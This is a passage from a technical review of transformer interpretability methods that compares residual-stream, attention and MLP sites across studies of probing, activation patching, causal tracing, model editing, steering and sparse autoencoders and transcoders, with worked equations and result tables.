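The strongest evidence that the residual stream can be unsteady comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team, working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, gave the model yes-or-no questions, each once with "yes" filled in as the answer and once with "no". They trained a probe on the stream at the answer token to tell factual answers from false ones, then applied it to the same kind of question placed after a conversation.

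To summarise the results, they calculated a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the false one scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation reverses the scores, the question adds −3. A negative total means the probe is labelling false answers as factual.

In the first test, the model was told during a conversation that it was "opposite day" and shown examples of wrong answers. The margin became negative within a few turns. The researchers thought the probe might have learned which answer the model was expected to give, so they added opposite-day prompts to the training data and trained a new probe. Opposite day no longer reversed the new probe's margin, but other conversations still did.

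One of those conversations was about whether the model was conscious, and another led it to describe spiritual energy centres called chakras and present itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The accuracy of the model's own answers to questions about chakras also fell, from 78% with no conversation to 0% afterwards, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

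A script written by another model caused the same reversal, so the model did not need to have written its own side of the conversation. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the signal switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Science fiction stories about similar topics had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the stream reflects the role the model is playing at that moment rather than a lasting change in what it knows.

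The reversal appeared as soon as a probe could detect factuality, about a third of the way through the model, and remained fairly consistent in later layers. A researcher who judged the signal by its smoothness across layers would have trusted it, even though its meaning had reversed. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion-parameter version, so tests on small models could miss it.

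The study recorded only the residual stream, so whether attention or MLP outputs would have given a steadier signal is unknown. An MLP output is calculated from the stream at the same token, so it may well change when the stream does. An attention head that draws only on the question, not the conversation, might be less affected, but someone would have to find such a head and test it.

### Which studies compared the sites

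| Treatment of the sites | Studies |
|---|---|
| Compared the stream with at least one kind of update or attention feature | Zhao and colleagues; Odonnat and colleagues; Robbani; *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*; *Knowing Before Answering*; *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*; *Steering at the Source* |
| Examined updates without testing whether they were steadier than the stream | Tuomi; Li and colleagues |
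| Assumed the stream | Henry; Abdelsalam and colleagues; Lampinen and colleagues; *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*; *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*; *As X, Do Y* |

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare the residual stream with complete attention and MLP outputs while varying the conversation history. Researchers could do this with existing methods by repeating the chakras conversation, recording all three sites at the answer token, rescaling the recordings, and checking whether a probe trained before the conversation reverses at every site.

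## Which site changes behaviour when it is altered?

A probe can find a signal that the model never uses. In the small sorting models, the first attention update stayed in the residual stream in full, but subtracting it before the second layer left almost every answer unchanged. To find out what a model relies on, researchers have to alter an activation and check whether the output changes. Altering the residual stream usually has the largest effect, but this is partly a result of how the method works.

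### What a patch carries with it

Suppose a researcher runs a model on two prompts and copies an activation at one token from the first run into the second. Copying the residual stream after layer k transfers the differences between the runs in the embedding and every update so far, while copying only layer k's MLP output transfers the difference in that one update. If each of 40 updates added 0.1 more in the first run than in the second along a direction that marks the right answer, copying the stream would transfer a difference of 4 along that direction, and copying the MLP output would transfer 0.1.

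Patching a single MLP's output may have no effect, even if that MLP contributed as much as any other sublayer, because later layers respond nonlinearly. Patching the residual stream also transfers any other differences between the two runs at that token, so researchers use prompts that differ in only one respect.

The size of the stream's effect is therefore less informative than the tokens and depths at which it appears. The tutorial *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* calls patching the stream the coarsest form of activation patching and recommends it as a first pass before patching attention and MLP layers.

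### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

The best-known comparison of the three sites comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with a deliberately damaged prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", it takes three runs:

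1. In the clean run, the model receives the normal prompt and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but reset chosen activations to their clean values, then let the model continue.

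If P is the probability of the right answer, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a site = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Over 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of this drop the researchers recovered at different sites.

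| What they restored | Token | Layer | Average recovery (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state of the stream | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten consecutive MLP outputs | Last token of the subject | Centred on 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last token of the subject | – | 1.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | Centred on 32 | About 8 |

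Restoring the stream also has strong effects in the last layers at the prompt's last token, where restoring the final state recovers the whole answer because the model computes its answer from that state. Meng and colleagues were more surprised by the earlier peak, at the end of the subject's name.

The table compares restoring one stream vector with restoring the attention or MLP outputs from ten consecutive layers, because restoring a single output had almost no effect. By layer 15, the stream contains about 30 such outputs, so it is not surprising that restoring one stream state recovered more probability than restoring ten MLP outputs. The size of the stream's lead is also uncertain, because an appendix to the paper puts the average probability after restoring the best layer's stream state at 15.0%, which would be a recovery of only 6.5 points.

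In a further experiment, the team restored a stream state at the subject's last token but froze the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between low and high layers. This suggests that the early stream identifies the subject, MLPs in the middle layers add facts about it, and attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. The team could locate the information by patching the stream, but had to intervene on the MLP and attention outputs to learn how the model processed it.

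Some prompts differ from the average. For a question about who makes Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the end of the name. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar overall pattern in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, but in that model the earliest attention layers also had a strong effect at the subject's last token.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reproduced the average separation between MLP and attention outputs but found that many individual facts don't show it. For grammatical agreement between words like "this" or "these" and the noun that follows, the order was reversed, with MLP outputs having their strongest effect around layers 30 to 35 and attention outputs around layer 25. Which kind of update matters, and at what depth, therefore depends on the task.

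### Tracing does not predict where editing works

Meng and colleagues used their results to decide where to edit the model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the matrix that produces one MLP layer's output, so that the model outputs a new fact when given the subject's name, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effect.

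Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. They traced each fact through the MLP outputs, edited the model at several different layers, and calculated a rewrite score for each edit:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Here P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5.

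At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with stronger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Some of this may be a ceiling effect. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict within most layers. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

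They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some do. An edit to one layer could then override what five or ten others contribute. They conclude that finding where a model carries information is a different problem from finding the best place to change it, but not that tracing is wrong. A researcher who wants to control a model therefore can't use tracing alone to choose between the stream and the updates.

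### A direction that works only when patched

An intervention can also succeed by creating a path that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 · h_1 + 2 · h_2 + 1 · h_3

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. Unit 3 alone determines the output.

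Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and patches in the activations from an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2.

| Run | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch changes the output to 5, so the direction appears to store the network's input, although unit 3 still has its old value. The difference between the runs came from unit 1, and the patch transferred part of it to unit 2.

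MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP converts 3,072 hidden activations into a 768-dimensional output, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on that output. Makelov and colleagues had the model complete sentences about Mary and John, a task in which it relies on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task.

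They trained two directions, one in that MLP's hidden activations and one in the residual stream after layer 8, so that patching along either would make the model respond as if the names had swapped places. The scores below show how much of the correct name's lead each patch removed. At 100% the two names tie on average, and above 100% the wrong name leads.

| What they patched | MLP hidden activations | Stream |
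|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output in a normal run. Patching all the hidden activations slightly favoured the right name. There was a direction with a stronger effect even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so a successful patch in the MLP is poor evidence of anything the model learned.

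The stream direction passed the same checks. Every direction in the stream affects at least one later component, so the team counted a direction as disconnected if it had no effect on how the three main name-copying heads compute where to attend. The trained direction was also close (cosine similarity 0.78) to the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names. Copying the trained direction alone had a larger effect than copying the whole stream, so copying more information does not always change behaviour more.

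Makelov and colleagues argue that the stream is less prone to this problem because everything that earlier layers add at a token passes through it. No parallel route at that token can bypass the patch. An MLP output lacks this protection because it is only one of many contributions to the stream. But the experiment found the misleading direction in the hidden activations, and it does not show that directions in MLP outputs mislead in the same way. Unlike those activations, an MLP output has no dimensions that the next matrix discards, because the model adds the whole output to the stream.

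The team found similar directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL and showed that such a direction can approximate a ROME edit across many middle layers. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. This could explain why editing works in layers where tracing finds little effect, because an edit may open a new path through an MLP that never stored the fact.

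Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary along dimensions that later weights map to zero, so genuine representations will often have a disconnected part too. As an example, they apply the test to unit 3 of the tiny network. Removing the disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so unit 3 fails the test even though the network uses it to compute the output.

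The example depends on leaving that vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally requires scaling the vector back to length 1, and it then changes the output to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when scaled this way, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a small example, and they base their argument on the language models.

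Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Patching the stream direction did so in 74.8% of cases. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the lead, because several components often share one signal and none of them can reverse the choice alone. Whichever measure is better, the stream was the more reliable place to alter this signal.

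### Later layers compensate for a removed update

The effect of removing an update can understate its importance, because later layers may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer often caused another to compensate. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a narrower example of this self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in ordinary text and after removing only one attention head. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared two quantities. One was the change in the correct token's logit. The other was the change in the head's direct effect, which is its own contribution to that logit as calculated by direct logit attribution. They define

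self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

Self-repair appeared in several families of models, especially for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's contribution, so the correct token's logit rose when the head's output was removed. Ranking heads by the damage from removing them could therefore place an important head near the bottom.

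Some of the repair requires no response from later attention or MLP layers. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If S and S' are the divisors before and after the removal, and no later layer responds, then

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) · original logit + (S/S') · change in direct effect

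If the original logit is 15, the ratio is 1.02 and the direct effect falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

Comparisons between sites depend on how much information from the original run later layers can still use. If a researcher removes one attention or MLP update, later layers can still use everything else in the residual stream. Replacing the whole stream at every token leaves them nothing from the original run. Replacing it at a single token falls in between, because attention can still bring in information from other positions.

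Layers also counteract one another in normal runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* compares the combined attention and MLP contributions of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

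To test whether the next layer was responding to the earlier one, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction, mostly in the lower part of the model. The correction was selective, cancelling many of the contribution's strongest components almost completely while strengthening others by about half.

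If a researcher steers by adding 3 along one of the cancelled directions, the next layer adds roughly −3, which cancels most of the change. The paper suggests this is why Anthropic's researchers had to raise features in Claude 3 Sonnet to as much as ten times their normal maximum, but it doesn't test the idea. Moving the intervention from the stream to the preceding MLP output would not help, because the next layer would receive the same input.

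### Steering heads, MLP outputs or the stream

Researchers can reproduce the effect of adding any fixed vector to an attention or MLP output by steering the residual stream instead. In a standard pre-norm model, adding a vector to either output is the same as adding it to the stream just afterwards. If the vector is added to a single attention head's shorter output, the output matrix maps it to a vector added to x_mid, the stream between attention and the MLP. Steering a head can't reproduce every change to the stream, because a head with 128 dimensions can move a 4,096-dimensional stream along at most 128 dimensions. If steering heads works better in practice, the reason must be how researchers choose the direction, strength, layer or tokens.

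*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites two early methods that use attention heads, one that alters the heads' outputs and one that alters the residual stream. Inference-time intervention aims to make a model's answers more truthful. It uses probes to find heads whose outputs distinguish true statements from false ones, then shifts those outputs in the truthful direction as the model writes. Function vectors are meant to make a model perform a chosen task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers average the outputs of a few heads over examples of the task, add the averages together, and add the result to the residual stream on a new prompt.

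The sites differ more when the change depends on the activation. Suppose the stream before an MLP has 3 along some direction and the MLP adds 2, for a total of 5. Doubling the MLP output raises the total to 7, while doubling the stream after the MLP raises it to 10. An edit to the stream after the MLP has to treat the two parts alike unless something else in the vector distinguishes them. Adila and colleagues prove a version of this and treat it as a limit on stream edits. But an edit that uses only the MLP output leaves out what attention and earlier layers supplied. In the Llama model Adila and colleagues measured, MLP outputs had only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the stream after the layer.

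They then compared trained edits with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. Their own edits add a learned vector to the stream after every layer. The vector is either fixed or, in a "rank-1" edit, scaled by an amount that depends on the stream. Two existing methods, LoFiT and JoLA, train small changes to attention heads. The table shows the average gap to full fine-tuning, in percentage points, over six benchmarks of common sense, science, mathematics and long lists of nested operations.

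| Model | LoFiT (heads) | JoLA (heads) | Stream, fixed vector | Stream, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −7.3 | −5.9 | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.5 | −5.5 | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −2.3 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9.2 | −8.9 | −1.7 | −0.9 |

The stream methods did much better than the head methods on both Llama models, but almost the same on Qwen. Most of the gap on the 8-billion-parameter Llama comes from one benchmark, Winogrande, in which the model must choose which of two nouns a sentence refers to. The head methods scored about 50% on it, the same as guessing, while the stream methods scored about 86%. On the other five benchmarks, the head methods trailed full fine-tuning by about 3 points on average and the stream methods by 1 to 2.

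Results with ReFT, another method that edits the stream, show that the site can't explain everything. Adila and colleagues applied ReFT at every layer, with about as many trained parameters as a larger version of their own method. It still trailed full fine-tuning by 2.8 to 10.9 points, depending on the model, while theirs came within 1 point. Two ways of editing the same site therefore differed about as much as edits to different sites. The task matters too. When the team trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow open-ended instructions, the two methods' answers were preferred over GPT-4 Turbo's 11.0% to 11.3% of the time, a difference too small to separate the methods given standard errors of about 0.5 points.

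Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate the effect of where they intervene from the effect of how they intervene. They also report mainly accuracy and the number of trained parameters, so it is unclear whether editing the residual stream at every layer disrupts a model's other abilities more than editing a few attention heads does.

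## Which site yields interpretable features?

With a probe or a steering vector, researchers choose a concept first and then look for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces a long list of features from recorded activations, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. An SAE trained on the residual stream describes what is present at some depth, while one trained on an attention or MLP output describes what a single layer adds.

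Suppose a model is processing a contract. The residual stream has had a component for "legal text" since layer 3, and the MLP in layer 10 adds one for "payment terms". An SAE on the stream after layer 10 needs features for both, but an SAE on layer 10's MLP output needs only the "payment terms" feature. If the "legal text" component stays until layer 20, SAEs on the stream at layers 11 to 20 will each need a feature for it too.

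### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b and c are learned constants. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used at Anthropic, training minimises

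loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. The directions are fixed at length 1 because otherwise the SAE could reduce the second term without using fewer features, by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

The penalty also shrinks feature activations. If an activation has strength a along a single feature's direction, and the SAE gives that feature the value f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf. This is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a signal of 3 becomes 2.5 and a signal of 0.4 becomes zero. Two newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps every feature above a learned threshold at full strength.

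Both designs still drop weak signals, and the site affects which signals are weak. Activations at different sites can differ in length by orders of magnitude, so Lieberum and colleagues rescaled each site to a standard size before training. After rescaling, a signal of 1 in an MLP output of length 10 is ten times as strong as the same signal in a stream of length 100. An SAE on the update is therefore more likely to find a faint signal that one layer adds, while an SAE on the stream is more likely to find a feature built up by several layers.

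### From MLP neurons to every site

Bricken and colleagues started by training SAEs on the hidden activations of the MLP in a one-layer model with 512 neurons, rather than on the stream or an update. Elhage and colleagues had already shown how to analyse a one-layer attention-only model by multiplying out its weights, but this doesn't work for an MLP because it is nonlinear, so researchers still had to interpret its neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team focused on one with 4,096. Most of its features were much easier to interpret than the neurons.

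These features are closely related to the MLP's update, because multiplying a feature's direction by the linear output matrix gives the vector that the feature adds to the stream. Bricken and colleagues noted that researchers could apply the same method to the stream or to attention heads, and others were already trying it on the stream. By April 2024 Anthropic was training SAEs on the stream of a four-layer model, according to its Transformer Circuits Thread, and work on Claude 3 Sonnet followed in May.

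Attention came next. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, joined the short vectors of all the heads in a layer end to end and trained one SAE on the result. They expected to find the same features in the finished attention output, which is a linear function of these vectors. But by stopping one step earlier, they could split each feature's direction into one slice per head and calculate each head's share:

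share of head k = length of slice k / sum of the lengths of all slices

If a feature has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 for two heads and zero for the rest, the first head's share is 57% and the second's is 43%. A feature in the stream can't be split this way because the heads' contributions are already mixed there.

Kissane and colleagues used these shares to examine the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads do several unrelated jobs. They also found hundreds of features for continuing a repeated phrase. One was active when a word that had earlier come before "board" appeared again, such as "black" in a text that already contained "blackboard". They knew of no such features from SAEs on MLPs and suggested that only attention layers compute them.

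Later projects each covered several sites. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs for *Gemma Scope*, with over 30 million features in total, using more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B for *Llama Scope*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to the Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*.

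| Project | Model | Sites | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | MLP hidden activations | The only one |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Stream | One, in the middle |
| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Heads' joined vectors | All |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Stream, attention, MLP output | All |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Stream, attention, MLP output, transcoders | All |
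| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Stream, attention, MLP output, transcoders | All |

Both *Gemma Scope* releases cover several sites, but their only single-site SAEs with a million features are for the residual stream. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the Gemma Scope team no longer prioritises basic research on SAEs, though it hopes others will find the tools useful.

### Why the scores don't compare

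One way to choose a site is to train the same kind of SAE on each and pick the one with the best scores. Lieberum and colleagues published such scores for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The SAEs left about the same share of variance unexplained for the stream, attention and MLPs. But replacing the original activations with the SAEs' reconstructions consistently harmed the model's predictions more on the stream than at the other two sites.

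This doesn't mean that the SAEs on the stream had learned worse features. Suppose the stream has length 100, an MLP output has length 10, and each SAE leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained. The errors then have lengths of about 45 and 4.5. Later layers therefore receive an error ten times as large from the stream's SAE, even though both SAEs are equally accurate relative to the length of the vectors they reconstruct.

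Another common score, loss recovered, can favour the stream for an equally irrelevant reason. It compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = 1 − (increase in loss with the SAE) / (increase in loss with zeros)

Suppose replacing the stream with an SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss by 0.4, while replacing it with zeros raises the loss by 8. The SAE's score is then 95%. If an SAE on an attention output raises the loss by 0.02, and zeros raise it by 0.1, the score is 80%. The SAE on the stream scores higher even though it raises the loss 20 times as much, because zeroing the stream does far more damage to the model than zeroing one attention layer usually does.

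Projects also define their scores differently. To calculate explained variance, He et al. divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation, while Lieberum et al. divide it by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose an activation has a constant part of length 9 and, at right angles to it, a varying part of length 3. An SAE that outputs only the constant part explains 90% of the variance by the first measure and 0% by the second. The first measure therefore makes sites with large constant parts look easier to reconstruct.

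Comparisons within a site are more informative. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error rose steeply over the first few tokens of a text at all three sites. It levelled off after about 100 tokens for attention outputs and more gradually for the residual stream. For MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention layers depend on distant context, while MLPs do more local work, such as recognising short phrases.

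There is less evidence on how interpretable the features are. Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 features per layer in GPT-2 small and judged 80% of them interpretable on average, ranging from 60% to 97% by layer. With only 30 features, a layer's score could easily be off by 14 points in either direction. In Gemma-2B, they judged 66% interpretable in the one layer they tested. Human raters also scored features from all three sites in Gemma 2 9B, but *Gemma Scope* reports the ratings by type of SAE, not by site, and the types scored about the same.

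A task offers a fairer comparison, because researchers can judge every site by the same outcome. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs in order to match verbs to their subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked the units at each site by estimated importance, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance survives:

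faithfulness = (circuit − everything averaged) / (full model − everything averaged)

The units were either features from *Llama Scope* or individual coordinates of the activations. Circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of coordinates of the MLP output. With a better method for estimating importance, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, matching the SAEs on MLP outputs.

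Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the MLP's nonlinearity, which acts on one hidden neuron at a time. Earlier studies had used the MLP output as the "neuron" baseline, so part of the SAEs' apparent advantage came from a poor choice of site. A small circuit may still be hard to understand, and matching verbs to subjects is a simple task, but the team also found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and changed the model's answers by altering them.

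### Transcoders use both kinds of site

An SAE on an MLP output can show that the layer added "France", but not what in the stream led it to do so. A transcoder connects the two. It takes the normalised stream that enters the MLP as its input and learns to predict the MLP's output, again using only a few features at a time:

f = σ(W_enc x + c)

predicted MLP output = W_dec f + b

Here σ is a function such as JumpReLU. Each feature responds to one direction in the stream and adds another. For example, a feature might respond to "Paris" and add "France".

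Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature affects another. With SAEs on the residual stream, a feature at layer 5 can affect a feature at layer 10 through the nonlinear MLPs in between, so the size of the effect depends on everything else in the stream. Transcoder features replace those MLPs. If the researcher also holds the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, the direct effect is a simple product. A feature with strength 3 that adds direction d contributes 3(d · e) to a later feature at the same token that responds to direction e.

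McDougall and colleagues also trained skip transcoders, which add a term W_skip x for the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the sparse features need to describe only the rest.

A transcoder for one layer still misses features that the model builds up over several layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this at Anthropic with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature responds to the stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If f_j is the list of feature strengths at layer j, then

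predicted m_k = D_(1→k) f_1 + D_(2→k) f_2 + … + D_(k→k) f_k

where D_(j→k) is a matrix of the directions that layer j's features add at layer k. If three MLPs in a row each strengthen "sarcasm", one feature can account for all three additions.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with its cross-layer transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, more often than with separate transcoders for each layer. To exclude easy tokens, they tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

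To explain a single prompt, the team adds back the remaining errors, fixes the attention patterns, and draws a graph of how the features affect one another. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows features for the first letters of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" strengthening a feature for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the model attends, which their method does not explain.

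The main drawback of cross-layer transcoders is their size. The small model has 17 MLP layers, so a cross-layer transcoder needs 153 D matrices, while separate transcoders would need 17 in total. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only on the two smallest Gemma 3 models. The extra features may also be less novel than they look. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", which fits what Arora and colleagues found.

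### Circuits from four states of the stream

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) used as few SAEs as possible, placing four in total on the residual stream, about ten layers apart. They objected that an earlier method needs three SAEs per layer, or 240 for a model with 80 layers. Because the stream is the only route to later layers, they reasoned that four would be enough to find everything the task depends on.

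To find a circuit, they trained a mask that switches each feature on or off at each token, aiming to match the model's performance with as few features as possible. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

Using only four SAEs also let Caples and colleagues avoid a problem with measuring circuits. Reconstruction errors add up when a researcher uses many SAEs, so the earlier method adds each error back as an extra unit that no one can interpret. A worse SAE leaves more information in its error, so the circuit needs fewer features and looks simpler. The team got good results without adding the errors back.

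One task was to predict what Python prints when a program looks up a name in a dictionary of ages. If the name is missing, the right answer begins with "Traceback", the start of an error message. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens, whether or not the repeated token was a key in the dictionary. The team used this to fool the model by making the ages the keys and the names the values, so that looking up "Ethan" should cause an error even though "Ethan" appears in the dictionary. The model assigned a probability of 66% to "1", the start of an age, and 8% to "Traceback".

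The approach worked less well on completing sentences about Mary and John. A name that the model reads at the start and uses at the end must have a feature in all four SAEs, even if the layers in between do nothing with it. With many possible names, the circuits became large and hard to analyse.

In the discussion under the post, one commenter called the argument that the residual stream contains everything "kind of trivial" and objected to skipping layers. The commenter pointed out that an SAE on the final layer alone would also capture everything needed for the answer but give almost no insight into how the model got there. Caples and colleagues agreed that their method can miss how and when the model computes something, but replied that the features at the bottlenecks still describe the inputs and outputs of each block of layers between them.

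Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on how far apart the bottlenecks are. Four were enough to find the dictionary bug, but the post did not compare them with SAEs at more layers, so it is unclear what they missed between those layers. The commenter later called scaling the method to a large model a notable achievement.

Caples and colleagues also proposed a compromise between the two kinds of site. A researcher could, for example, train an SAE on the residual stream at layer 20 minus the stream at layer 10. This difference is the sum of the updates in between, so a name that stays in the stream unchanged would cancel out.

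### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

Separate SAEs on the stream produce duplicate features, and the pass-through names are one example. McDougall and colleagues found this when they tried to combine SAEs from several layers into one larger model and kept selecting features for the same concept. They fixed the problem by excluding later features that closely matched one they had already chosen. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) add in *SCALAR* that training each layer's SAE in isolation makes circuits larger than they need to be, because early features affect several later ones.

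Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tackle the duplication with residualised SAEs. They choose a few layers and fit a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts the stream at each chosen layer from the stream at the one before. If h_1 and h_2 are the streams at two such layers, the second SAE is trained only on the part that the prediction misses:

r = h_2 − (A h_1 + c)

If A were the identity matrix and c were zero, this would be the difference Caples and colleagues proposed. A fitted map also removes information that has moved to a new direction, if the move is linear. The method rebuilds h_2 by applying the map to the reconstruction of h_1 and adding the second SAE's output.

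The tests used four layers of Pythia-1.4B and sets of four to seven layers of Gemma 2 9B. The table compares residualised SAEs with ordinary SAEs on the residual stream. Its ranges cover different numbers of active features in Pythia and different spacings between layers in Gemma.

| Measure | Ordinary | Residualised | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, Pythia | 0.823–0.902 | 0.780–0.864 | Higher |
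| Similarity of each direction to its closest match, Pythia, 80 active features | 0.222 | 0.189 | Lower |
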